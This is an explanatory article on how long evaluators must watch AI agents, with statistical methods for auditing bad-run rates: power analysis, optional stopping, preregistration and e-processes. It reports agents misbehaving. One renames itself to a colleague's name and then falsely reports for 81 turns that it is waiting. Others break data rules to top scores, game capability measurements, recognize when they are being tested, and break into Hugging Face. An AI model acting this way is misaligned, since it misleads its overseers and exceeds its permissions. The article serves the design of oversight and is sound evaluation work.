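# How long evaluators must watch an AI agent before judging its behavior

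## What evaluators watch and what "long enough" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, browse websites, edit files and send messages. Companies now leave such agents to work alone for hours or days. Before a company releases an agent, and sometimes afterwards, evaluators set it tasks and watch for unwanted behavior, such as cheating on the task, deleting a user's files or breaking into someone else's computer. Some evaluators work for the company and others for government institutes or outside organizations, but they have no agreed rule for deciding when they have watched enough. The decision is difficult partly for statistical reasons and partly because "long enough" can refer to quite different lengths.

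### Agents, runs and trajectories

The software around the model, commonly called a harness or scaffold, turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back and controls when the work continues. An evaluation of an agent therefore tests "the harness and the model working together", as the AI company Anthropic puts it in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Asking a model how it would behave is much easier than watching it, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that it is a poor substitute. A questionnaire might tell the model in a few sentences that its replacement arrives tomorrow, then ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to find that fact among many emails, chat messages and file listings, and it could actually make the copy. They concede that it is still an open empirical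 question whether the answers predict the conduct. They also distinguish what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A single success is strong evidence of a capability, but evaluators need repeated runs to measure a propensity because they have to see how often the behavior occurs.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end or the cut-off. Anthropic's engineers say "trial" for the same thing, while Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, say "epoch". The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's responses within one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a chain:

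C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ holds the opening instructions, each G is what the model generates at a step, each R is what the environment sends back, and ⊕ means "followed by".

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. An auditor who read only the last 81 turns would have missed both and judged the agent harmless.

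An agent given the same task twice will usually do something different the second time. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally picking each by a weighted random draw. Evaluators can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token. Runs still differ, because servers process requests in batches and round their arithmetic slightly differently from one moment to the next, which occasionally changes which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents and found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Each token is input for everything after it, so a small early difference can grow into a different strategy. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt,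 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five.

How much runs differ depends on the agent and the task. *ReFold* (2026) reports results for seven coding configurations, each run twice on the same 50 tasks. In six of the seven, the total number solved changed by at most three between runs, although two to seven tasks went from solved to unsolved and two to seven went the other way. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much steadier in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran it five times on each of 50 computer tasks. It got full marks in all five runs on 42 tasks and in none on six. Strong agents may be consistent on tasks well within their ability. But consistent scores are weak evidence about rare conduct. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of its runs, a set of five runs will show no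 misbehavior 77% of the time.

### Three lengths

The number of runs is the sample size, and it limits how precisely an evaluator can say how often something happens.

Steps, tokens and hours can give different measures of a run's length. Pilditch and colleagues examined a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The main agent made about 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work, so counting only the main agent's output would have missed most of it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) counts cumulative tokens instead of hours, because clock time mixes the model's speed with that of everything around it, and several agents working in parallel can produce far more text in an hour than one can. Token counts are easier to reproduce, but they don't measure how much an action matters, as the two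 actions that mattered out of 98 show.

A long run is also different from a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "horizon" only for the number of steps a task requires, not for how much text a model can take in at once or whether the system remembers anything between sessions. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn a twenty-step task into eighty steps. The length of the run an evaluator observes therefore depends partly on the agent's errors.

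The third length is the calendar time evaluators get, which they rarely choose themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen, gives a range from three working days (the UK institute with Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026) to about four weeks (the evaluator METR with OpenAI's GPT-5, in 2025). An AI model drafted the list from public documents, and miclchen spot-checked it.

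The three lengths trade off against each other. A hundred 22-minute runs take about 37 hours one after another. A hundred week-long runs would take almost two years, so an evaluator who has only a week must run them in parallel. At 13 million tokens each, they would use 1.3 billion tokens. Many evaluators couldn't do this even if they had the money. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers told Axios that they often share one rate-limited connection to the model and quickly hit usage caps. So evaluators usually do either many short runs or a few long ones.

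A snapshot evaluation treats many short runs, or one short test period, as evidence of how an agent behaves in general. Extended observation uses runs, or a period of use, long enough to approach the length of the agent's real work. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) complain that most agent evaluations "look like exams", with a score after minutes or hours, while the systems being tested may go on to work for weeks or months. They ran five simulated towns of AI agents for 15 days each, four with a single model and one with a mixture. The towns began with identical roles and rules, but their outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population, which an hour-long test would not have shown. But each kind of town ran only once, and identical agents differ so much from run to run that it is hard to know how much of the difference came from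 the models and how much from luck. The differences were also visible within the first week, so it is unclear how much of the 15 days the observers needed.

Snapshots have the opposite weakness. An evaluator who watches a hundred runs of 20 steps sees the first 20 steps a hundred times but never sees what the agent does at step 500.

### From runs to a verdict

A bad run is one in which the behavior the auditor is looking for occurs at least once, and the bad-run rate is the probability that a run under stated conditions is bad. For *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 312 times under fixed settings, each time asking them to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the delivered programs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on labelled examples meant only for evaluation, which gives a bad-run rate of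 about 3%, pooled over six pairings of harness and model. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so an evaluator who looked only at performance would have picked a rule-breaker as the winner. The paper also cites METR's finding that o3, an older OpenAI model, cheated in 7 of 164 attempts, or about 4%, and a benchmark on which one family of agents gamed the specification in up to 47.9% of runs.

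The stated conditions matter because a rate measured with one harness, one set of tasks and one run length may not hold for others. It may not even hold for the same work outside the test, since models increasingly learn to recognize when someone is evaluating them, as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

Suppose an auditor must tell apart two agents by watching only their runs. One misbehaves in 1% of runs, which the auditor will tolerate, and the other in 5%, which is concerning. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of condemning the first agent and at most a 5% chance of clearing the second. For simplicity, assume that the runs are independent and that the auditor recognizes every bad run. These error limits don't cover agents with rates between 1% and 5%, such as the flight-delay programs with their 3% rate.

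A false alarm is calling a benign agent or run concerning, and a false clearance is calling a concerning one benign. An auditor who condemns any agent with a bad run among its first ten will falsely condemn the 1% agent nearly one time in ten. An auditor who clears any agent after 40 clean runs will falsely clear the 5% agent about one time in eight, and both error rates exceed the auditor's limits.

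Testing can also end before the evidence supports either verdict. An unresolved verdict is awkward for a company with a release date, but it does not mean the model passed. The evaluation organization Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop, according to miclchen's account of Anthropic's documentation. Capability measurements can also be inconclusive. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete by itself, but the model kept finding ways to score well without doing the work. The estimate ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and METR dismissed the range as meaningless.

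No number of clean runs can show that an agent never misbehaves. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs will produce twenty clean runs in a row 82% of the time, and one that misbehaves in 5% of runs will do so 36% of the time, so an auditor who reports only "twenty runs, nothing found" has ruled out very little. An auditor who calls an agent benign has to say what rate of misbehavior the evidence excludes, for example "below 5%, with 95% confidence, on tasks of this kind and runs of this length".

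An auditor can reach a verdict of "concerning" much more quickly. If an act is so grave that the auditor would not accept it even once in many thousands of runs, one confirmed instance is enough. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. That breach was concerning regardless of how often the models would do it again. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue more generally that, for safety, a few departures from good behavior can weigh heavily in the overall judgment.

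This shortcut does not work for behavior that the auditor tolerates at some low rate, because an agent that misbehaves in an acceptable 1% of runs still has a 63% chance of at least one bad run in a hundred. The auditor must also confirm that the bad output came from the agent. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one agent system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the lead agent and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

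The hazard describes when in a run bad behavior tends to start. It is the chance that bad behavior first occurs at the next step or token, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard is the same value h at every step, a run of T steps is bad with probability 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h = 0.05%, the agent's bad-run rate is 1.0% in 20-step runs, which the auditor tolerates. In 100-step runs, the same agent's rate is 4.9%, which is close to the concerning case. If the hazard is instead zero until step 200 and then jumps, every 20-step run will be clean, no matter how many the auditor does.

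### Five answers

The simplest answer is to fix the number of runs in advance, and Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing it by power analysis, which calculates how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size. An auditor can instead test after every run and stop when the evidence suffices, using statistics such as e-processes, which stay valid even when the results determine when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports sound conclusions from as few as 20 observations in some cases. Others hold that the length of each run matters most and that the agent should work for as long as its real job lasts. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) argues that the only sure way to know how an agent behaves after a month is to run it for a month. A decision theorist would set the length using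 costs and prior beliefs, and stop once another run costs more than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Evaluators can also accept that testing before release will always be too short, and keep watching the agent once people are using it.

The best answer depends partly on facts about AI agents. Testing after every run is worthwhile only if stopping rules achieve their stated error rates on real systems and finish sooner. If a person or a program can reliably judge an unfinished run, evaluators can cut long runs short and do more of them. Short runs will reveal most bad behavior if it tends to come early, but evaluators will need long ones if it comes late. Rarity also matters, because an auditor with a week may well find behavior that occurs in one run in twenty, but hardly any test before release will find behavior that occurs in one in a hundred thousand.

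## The case for fixing the number of runs in advance

In a fixed-sample test, the auditor writes down before the first run how many runs to do and how many bad ones will make the agent concerning. The auditor then does every run, counts the bad ones and compares the count with that threshold. People may look at the tally during the test, but they can't change the test or the threshold in response. This is rigid, but it makes the error rates easy to calculate. It also prevents anyone, including a company with a release date, from ending the test when the results suit them.

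### Why 181 runs

The two numbers come from a power analysis, which here means finding the smallest sample that separates the 1% agent from the 5% agent within the auditor's error limits. If runs are independent and each is bad with probability p, the chance of exactly k bad runs in n is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are the bad ones. Suppose the auditor does 181 runs and raises the alarm at five or more bad ones. An agent then passes if it has between zero and four:

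| Bad runs in 181 | Agent with a 1% rate | Agent with a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.22% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 29.65% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 26.95% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 16.24% | 1.32% |
| 4 | 7.30% | 3.08% |
| 0 to 4 (agent passes) | 96.37% | 4.92% |

The 1% agent sets off a false alarm 3.6% of the time, and the 5% agent gets a false clearance 4.9% of the time. No smaller fixed sample works. With 180 runs, the chance of a false clearance is 5.07%. If the auditor lowers the alarm threshold to four bad runs, catching the 5% agent often enough takes at least 153 runs, and with that many the chance of a false alarm is 6.9%.

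A pass therefore rules out a bad-run rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. An agent with a 3% rate, which the error limits don't cover, will fail about 63% of the time.

Auditors who can't do 181 runs will be tempted to adjust the assumptions. With 60 runs, the alarm has to be set at three bad runs to keep false alarms under 5%, and the 5% agent then passes 42% of the time. Sixty runs can reliably distinguish a 1% rate only from rates of about 10% or higher, so an auditor might redefine the concerning rate as 10% to justify doing only 60. This has happened in medicine. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) described eight trials whose organizers had justified small samples, of around 30 to 50 patients per treatment, by assuming that one treatment would double the median survival or disease-free time.

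The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 181 runs are about ten attempts at each of 18 tasks, they probably aren't, because some tasks will provoke bad behavior more often than others. With a correlation of just 0.1 between attempts at the same task, 181 runs provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. An auditor can use many different tasks or plan for a larger total, but has to decide this beforehand too.

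A fixed number also makes results comparable. If one company's agent gets 60 runs and another's gets 300, and both misbehave in 1% of runs, the first has a 45% chance of showing at least one bad run and the second has a 95% chance. A reader who sees only "misbehavior found" or "none found" could mistake this difference in the number of runs for a difference in behavior. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, lists comparability among its principles for designing a test. It recommends designing the protocol first and choosing numbers of test items and trials that balance statistical power against the budget.

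### What happens when the auditor looks early

Suppose the auditor still plans 181 runs but checks the tally after each one, and condemns the agent as soon as the result is significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level, meaning that a 1% agent would have had at most a 5% chance of doing at least that badly in that many runs. Each check on its own has at most a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a 1% agent, but the chance that at least one of the checks does so is higher than 5%.

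One bad run within the first five is enough for an alarm, because an agent that behaves badly in 1% of runs produces at least one that early only 4.9% of the time. This is already close to the 5% false-alarm rate the auditor meant to allow. If the first five runs are clean, the test continues, and two bad runs within the first 35 also raise the alarm. This second chance for a false alarm brings the total to 8.3%. Three bad runs within 82 bring it to 10.9%, four within 137 to 12.8%, and five within 181 to 13.5%, nearly three times the 5% the auditor believes it to be.

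The observed rate of bad behavior fluctuates as runs accumulate, and an auditor who can stop at any moment will stop at a peak. Later clean runs would often have brought the rate back down. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, the auditor reports a peak only if it falls on the last run.

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly repeated testing raises the error rate, and gave exact results for yes-or-no outcomes. Pocock later tabulated the increase for trials that compare two equally good treatments and test the data at equal intervals. The last column gives the stricter threshold that each test must use to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

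| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding if each look uses 5% | Threshold per look that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

The table assumes a continuous measurement and counts false findings in either direction, so its figures don't apply exactly to an audit. The auditor above looked 181 times but had a 13.5% chance of a false alarm, close to the table's figure for five looks. Only a new bad run can set off an alarm, and bad runs are rare, so most of the looks couldn't add to that chance.

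If an auditor keeps looking at the results until something turns up, with no limit on the number of looks, the chance of a false finding reaches 100%. Suppose the looks come after 1,000 runs, 100,000 runs, 10 million runs and so on. At each look, the data from the previous one make up only 1% of the total, so they hardly affect the new result. Each look therefore carries an almost independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and with infinitely many looks, one is bound to occur. It may take a long time, since even a thousand evenly spaced looks give only a 53% chance.

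Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* argues bluntly for fixing the sample size in advance. A/B tests compare two versions of a web page on live visitors. If you decide when to stop one by watching the current estimate, Miller warns, "your reported significance levels are garbage". Bayesian statisticians don't think the reason for stopping should change what the data mean. Some tests are also designed to be checked after every run, and they can settle the running example with fewer runs on average. But neither point justifies an auditor applying an ordinary 5% test repeatedly and reporting the result as if it came from a single test.

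Adding runs after the planned end causes the same problem. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) discuss it for robotics, where researchers usually manage only 10 to 60 trials per setting. If a fixed-sample test doesn't show which of two robot controllers is better, the researchers can't add trials and test again without losing the test's guarantee. Repeating a whole audit also raises the risk of error. If a company that fails may request a second set of 181 runs, and passing either set is enough, the 5% agent's chance of being falsely cleared rises from 4.9% to 9.6%.

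### Stopping too soon on good news

Early stopping can also clear an agent too soon, which is probably the more dangerous mistake in a safety audit. Suppose the auditor clears the agent as soon as an ordinary 5% test would rule out a 5% bad-run rate. That happens if there are no bad runs in the first 59, or at most one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181. Each check alone would clear an agent with a 5% bad-run rate no more than 5% of the time, but together they clear it 11.7% of the time.

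Clinical trials have a related practice called stopping for futility, which means ending a trial early because the treatment no longer looks likely to show a benefit. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, point out that this alone does not increase false positives but does reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. A drug trial that stops for futility may deprive patients of a useful drug. Similarly, an audit that stops early because the first few dozen runs were clean may let a harmful agent go into use.

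### Exaggerated estimates

Even when the verdict is right, stopping early can give the auditor a bad estimate of how often the agent misbehaves. An auditor who stops and condemns an agent after one bad run in the first five will report a rate of at least 20%, whether the true rate is 5% or 1%.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured this kind of exaggeration in medicine. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to be working with 424 trials that had not stopped early but addressed the same 63 medical questions. Reviewers decided which trials were similar enough to match without seeing their results. For each question, the team compared the trials' relative risks, meaning the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the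 relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). So if the other trials showed a 20% cut in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled.

The gap depended heavily on the number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome the trial was counting. The ratio was 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 above that. An audit that stops at its fifth bad run has five events, which would put it in the lowest group. Most of the stopped trials had a formal stopping rule, but having one made no significant difference once the team accounted for the number of events.

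Berry, Carlin and Connor, in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), objected that the comparison sorted trials by their own results. A trial stops early only if its effect looks large, so a group of stopped trials will show larger effects than the rest. In the same exchange of letters, Goodman and colleagues added that the estimates are about right on average across all the trials a stopping procedure produces, including those that run to the end. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that stopped trials tend to overestimate effects, but called the bias modest and said researchers too rarely apply the existing corrections. Bassler's team replied with a second comparison, against all the trials on each question including the stopped ones, which gave a ratio of 0.85.

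As the critics argue, 0.71 probably overstates the exaggeration. But their defense works only for someone who can average over many trials. A person who reads one audit that ended in an early alarm has a result that stood out because it was high, and has no completed audits to average it with. Corrections help. If an auditor runs the 5% agent until its fifth bad run and divides five by the number of runs, the estimate averages a little over 6%, but dividing four by one less than the number of runs removes the bias. The auditor can also announce the verdict early and continue to run 181 for the estimate.

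### Planned looks

An auditor who plans 181 runs can stop at the fifth bad one, because later runs cannot change the verdict. Stopping there changes neither error rate, and an agent that behaves badly in 5% of runs reaches its fifth bad run after about 100 runs on average. The auditor can also stop early at other points if they schedule those points in advance and use stricter thresholds to compensate. Statisticians call such plans group-sequential designs.

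Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look, which for five looks is 1.58%. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first, when results vary the most, and relaxes later. Ciolino and colleagues show that with five looks, its final threshold is about 4%, so a trial that runs to the end loses little power compared with one with no interim looks. This boundary seems the better choice for an audit, unless raising an alarm early is more important than keeping a good deal of power at the end.

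Both methods, in their original form, need a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. Alpha spending removes that requirement. A formula chosen in advance sets how much of the total permitted false-alarm rate, which statisticians call alpha, researchers may have used once a given fraction of the data is in. If a look comes at 53% of the data instead of 50%, they recalculate the threshold.

Ciolino and colleagues give the schedule of a Brazilian stroke trial that tested the mechanical removal of clots:

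| Share of planned patients followed up | Stop for benefit if the one-sided p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0125 |
| 50% | 0.0161 |
| 75% | 0.0203 |
| 100% | 0.0248 |

At the first look, with 174 of 690 planned patients followed up, the p-value was 0.004 and the organizers stopped the trial. The odds ratio in favor of the procedure was 2.24, and 2.28 when they included all 221 patients who had enrolled by then.

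The auditor in the running example could do something similar by looking after runs 60, 120 and 181, and condemning the agent for four bad runs at the first look or five at either of the others. The chance of a false alarm would rise only from 3.6% to 3.7%, and the chance of a false clearance would stay at 4.9%. The auditor would catch the 5% agent by run 60 about 35% of the time and by run 120 about 73% of the time. Clearing an agent early is harder, because the chance of a false clearance is already close to its limit. Even clearing only agents with no bad runs in the first 90 would raise that chance to 5.4%, so the auditor would have to add runs at the end.

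### Do evaluators keep to a plan?

The obvious objection is that real agent tests rarely follow a plan set in advance. Evaluators may learn from the first runs that the harness is broken or that a content filter is shutting the agent down. The agent may do something nobody had thought to look for, or access to the model may end within days. By the end, even an honest evaluator may be unable to say which runs were the test and which were preparation.

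The available guidance doesn't settle the matter. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published the same year, warns that common ways of analyzing benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge the uncertainty. The document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover tests of agents or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though it says many of the practices carry over to agents. It also allows evaluators to adjust prompts over successive runs, for example to find the upper limit of a model's ability, provided they document each change. That makes sense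 for measuring ability, but an auditor measuring a bad-run rate would have to keep such tuning runs out of the 181.

In medicine, too, having a plan did not guarantee discipline. Pocock reported on a survey of 40 cancer trials, and 34 had specified the number of patients in advance. Yet 33 had analyzed their results midway. Of the 38 for which the survey had an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none.

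Defenders of fixed samples reply that evaluators can be required to commit to a plan in advance. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that agent experiments need it more than most because there are so many defensible ways to run them. To show this, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people typically show. A researcher who reported only some of the combinations could have supported almost any conclusion. Vaccaro also lists the number of samples as a loophole, since a researcher can vary it and report selectively.

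Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration has much use "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that this ease is the problem, because researchers can keep trying until something works and no reader will know. This reply is strongest for short runs. When a single run uses millions of tokens, few auditors will secretly do a thousand, but they will feel more pressure to stop early once the results look acceptable. Registering the sample size also guards against stopping early.

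Preregistration can allow for repairs. Vaccaro accepts staged designs if the rules for moving between stages are set beforehand. For instance, an auditor could register that if more than two of the first 20 runs crash, the team will fix the harness, discard all 20 and start the count again. The trigger has to be crashes, not bad behavior, because restarting in response to the agent's behavior would be another form of optional stopping.

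Preregistration has also worked in practice with language models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its evaluation on 14 existing models and then, on March 25, 2026, registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for excluding outputs and the thresholds. It then applied the protocol to six models released afterwards, treating the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and the other five as exploratory follow-ups. Evaluators who test models before release are well placed to do the same, because they can write the plan before they have access to the model.

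But *Reproducibility* found in 2025 that AI research venues did not require preregistration, so for now pressure to preregister has to come from reporting standards. To meet *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, developers must state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. The third-party option matters for audits of misbehavior, where a public plan could reveal the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes the question of whether the evaluation itself was verifiably registered before it was built.

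A dishonest researcher can still run tests in private and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, but admits that they could lie about those too. Lying is riskier when records could expose it, and when an auditor uses a model through a company's servers, those servers log every run.

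## The case for testing after every run

With some measures of evidence, an auditor can check the results after every run and stop whenever the evidence suffices, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. The chance of a false alarm still stays at or below 5% over the whole test.

The idea came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. A US Navy captain complained that it was wasteful to fire every round of a planned comparison when an experienced ordnance officer could sometimes see after a few hundred that one method was better. The problem reached the statistician Abraham Wald, whose *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) described a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator sets the acceptable risk of each of the two possible errors beforehand.

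*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) presents the modern version of this argument, which is that researchers need methods under which peeking at results does no harm. Statisticians have warned against peeking since the 1940s, with little effect. In one anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

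### Evidence that multiplies

After each run, the auditor can ask how much more probable the result was for a 5% agent than for a 1% agent. A clean run has a probability of 95% for one and 99% for the other, a ratio of about 0.96. A bad run has a probability of 5% against 1%, a ratio of 5. Multiplying the ratios from all the runs so far gives the likelihood ratio. After n runs, k of them bad, it is

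Eₙ = 5^k × (0.95/0.99)^(n − k)

It starts at 1, rises when the agent misbehaves and sinks slowly while the agent behaves. One bad run outweighs 39 clean ones.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, 1945) compares this number with two thresholds after every run. In the running example, the auditor condemns the agent if E reaches 20, clears it if E falls to 1/20, and otherwise does another run.

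The number 20 is easier to understand if E is a gambler's wealth. Suppose a casino believes that the agent misbehaves in exactly 1% of runs, and offers fair odds of 99 to 1 on the next run being bad. A gambler starts with $1 and always stakes 4.04% of their wealth. If the run is clean, they lose the stake, which multiplies their wealth by 0.96. If it is bad, they win 99 times the stake, or four times their wealth, which multiplies their wealth by 5. These are the same two factors as before, so the gambler's wealth in dollars always equals the likelihood ratio.

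If the casino is right about the 1%, the gambler's money is multiplied on average by 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. If the gambler gets rich, the agent probably misbehaves more than 1% of the time. The gambler could stake a different share, but as Ramdas and colleagues explain, betting according to the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of the gambler's money grow fastest on average when the alternative, here the 5% rate, is true.

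### Why 20 is high enough

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how often such a gambler gets lucky. If someone starts with 1, never goes into debt and makes only fair or unfavorable bets, then

P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding 20, however long they play.

In the proof, the gambler goes home the first time their wealth reaches 20. Choosing when to leave can't make a fair game profitable, so their average wealth on leaving is at most 1. If they reach 20 with probability P, those evenings contribute at least 20P to the average, and the other evenings can't contribute less than zero. So 20P is at most 1, and P is at most 1/20. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) describes Ville's inequality as a generalization of Markov's, which follows from the same argument for one quantity at one moment.

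An auditor who condemns an agent when E reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever condemning an agent whose true rate is 1%. This limit holds however many times the auditor checks, and even if the testing stops for a reason unrelated to the data, such as the money running out. The same reasoning applies to clearing an agent, because 1/E is the wealth of someone betting against a 5% rate. If the auditor clears an agent when E falls to 1/20, an agent whose true rate is 5% has at most a 5% chance of being cleared.

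The likelihood ratio is the simplest e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 whenever one stops testing. *On E-Backtesting* notes that any sequential test with a false-alarm rate of at most α can be rewritten as an e-process, so in a sense every such test uses one. The e-process equals 0 until the test rejects the hypothesis and 1/α from then on.

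The guarantee also holds when the person who decides to stop has a stake in the result. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider a drug company that pays a regulator's entry cost, runs a trial for as long as it likes, and then receives a reward that depends on the data. They prove that a company with an ineffective drug can't expect to profit, whatever its stopping rule, if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. An AI company that wants its agent cleared is in a similar position. It has to refute the hypothesis that the agent is concerning, so the relevant wealth is 1/E.

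Testing after every run helps with repeated audits. If a company that fails a fixed test can demand a second one, a 5% agent's chance of passing nearly doubles. With an e-process, the auditor can let the company continue, but the earlier evidence still counts. An agent condemned after two bad runs in seven would need 146 clean runs in a row to bring E down from 20 to 1/20. However long the company continues, a 5% agent has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared.

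### Runs that depend on one another

Ville's argument never used independence. Suppose that, given everything that has happened so far, the next run will be bad with probability r. The expected factor is then

5r + (0.95/0.99)(1 − r)

which equals 1 when r is 1% and is smaller when r is smaller. The bets stay fair or unfavorable as long as r never exceeds 1%. The agent's rate may drift below that, or depend on earlier runs, and the auditor may even choose the next task after seeing the last result. The limit on false clearances needs the opposite condition, that r never falls below 5%.

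The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Sequential probability ratio test* confirms that the error limits still hold when runs are not independent, although the usual formulas for the average number of runs do not. This looks like a clear advantage over the fixed test, whose 181 runs provide only as much information as about 95 independent ones if attempts at the same task are slightly correlated.

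But the condition applies to every run, and an agent can misbehave in 5% of runs on average without meeting it. Suppose an audit uses 18 tasks, and the agent misbehaves in 90% of attempts at one of them and never at the others, which averages to 5%. If the auditor makes ten attempts at each task in turn and that task comes ninth or later, the agent won't have misbehaved in the first 73 runs, and the auditor will clear it. The task comes that late in more than half of the possible orderings. Drawing a task at random before every run, with repeats allowed, solves the problem because each run then has a 5% chance of misbehavior regardless of earlier results.

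When many agents run at once, bad runs may tend to finish sooner than clean ones, perhaps because cheating is quicker than working. An auditor who counts runs as they finish would then overestimate the share of bad runs early on. Counting runs in the order they started avoids this.

### The example, run by run

With thresholds at 20 and 1/20, the whole test fits in a small table.

| Bad runs so far | Raise the alarm if they all came by run | Clear the agent at run |
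|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 73 |
| 1 | – | 113 |
| 2 | 7 | 153 |
| 3 | 47 | 193 |
| 4 | 87 | 233 |
| 5 | 127 | 273 |

The test clears the agent after 73 runs if none are bad. Two bad runs within the first seven raise the alarm, because 25 × 0.96⁵ is just over the threshold of 20. Each additional bad run raises both limits by 40 runs.

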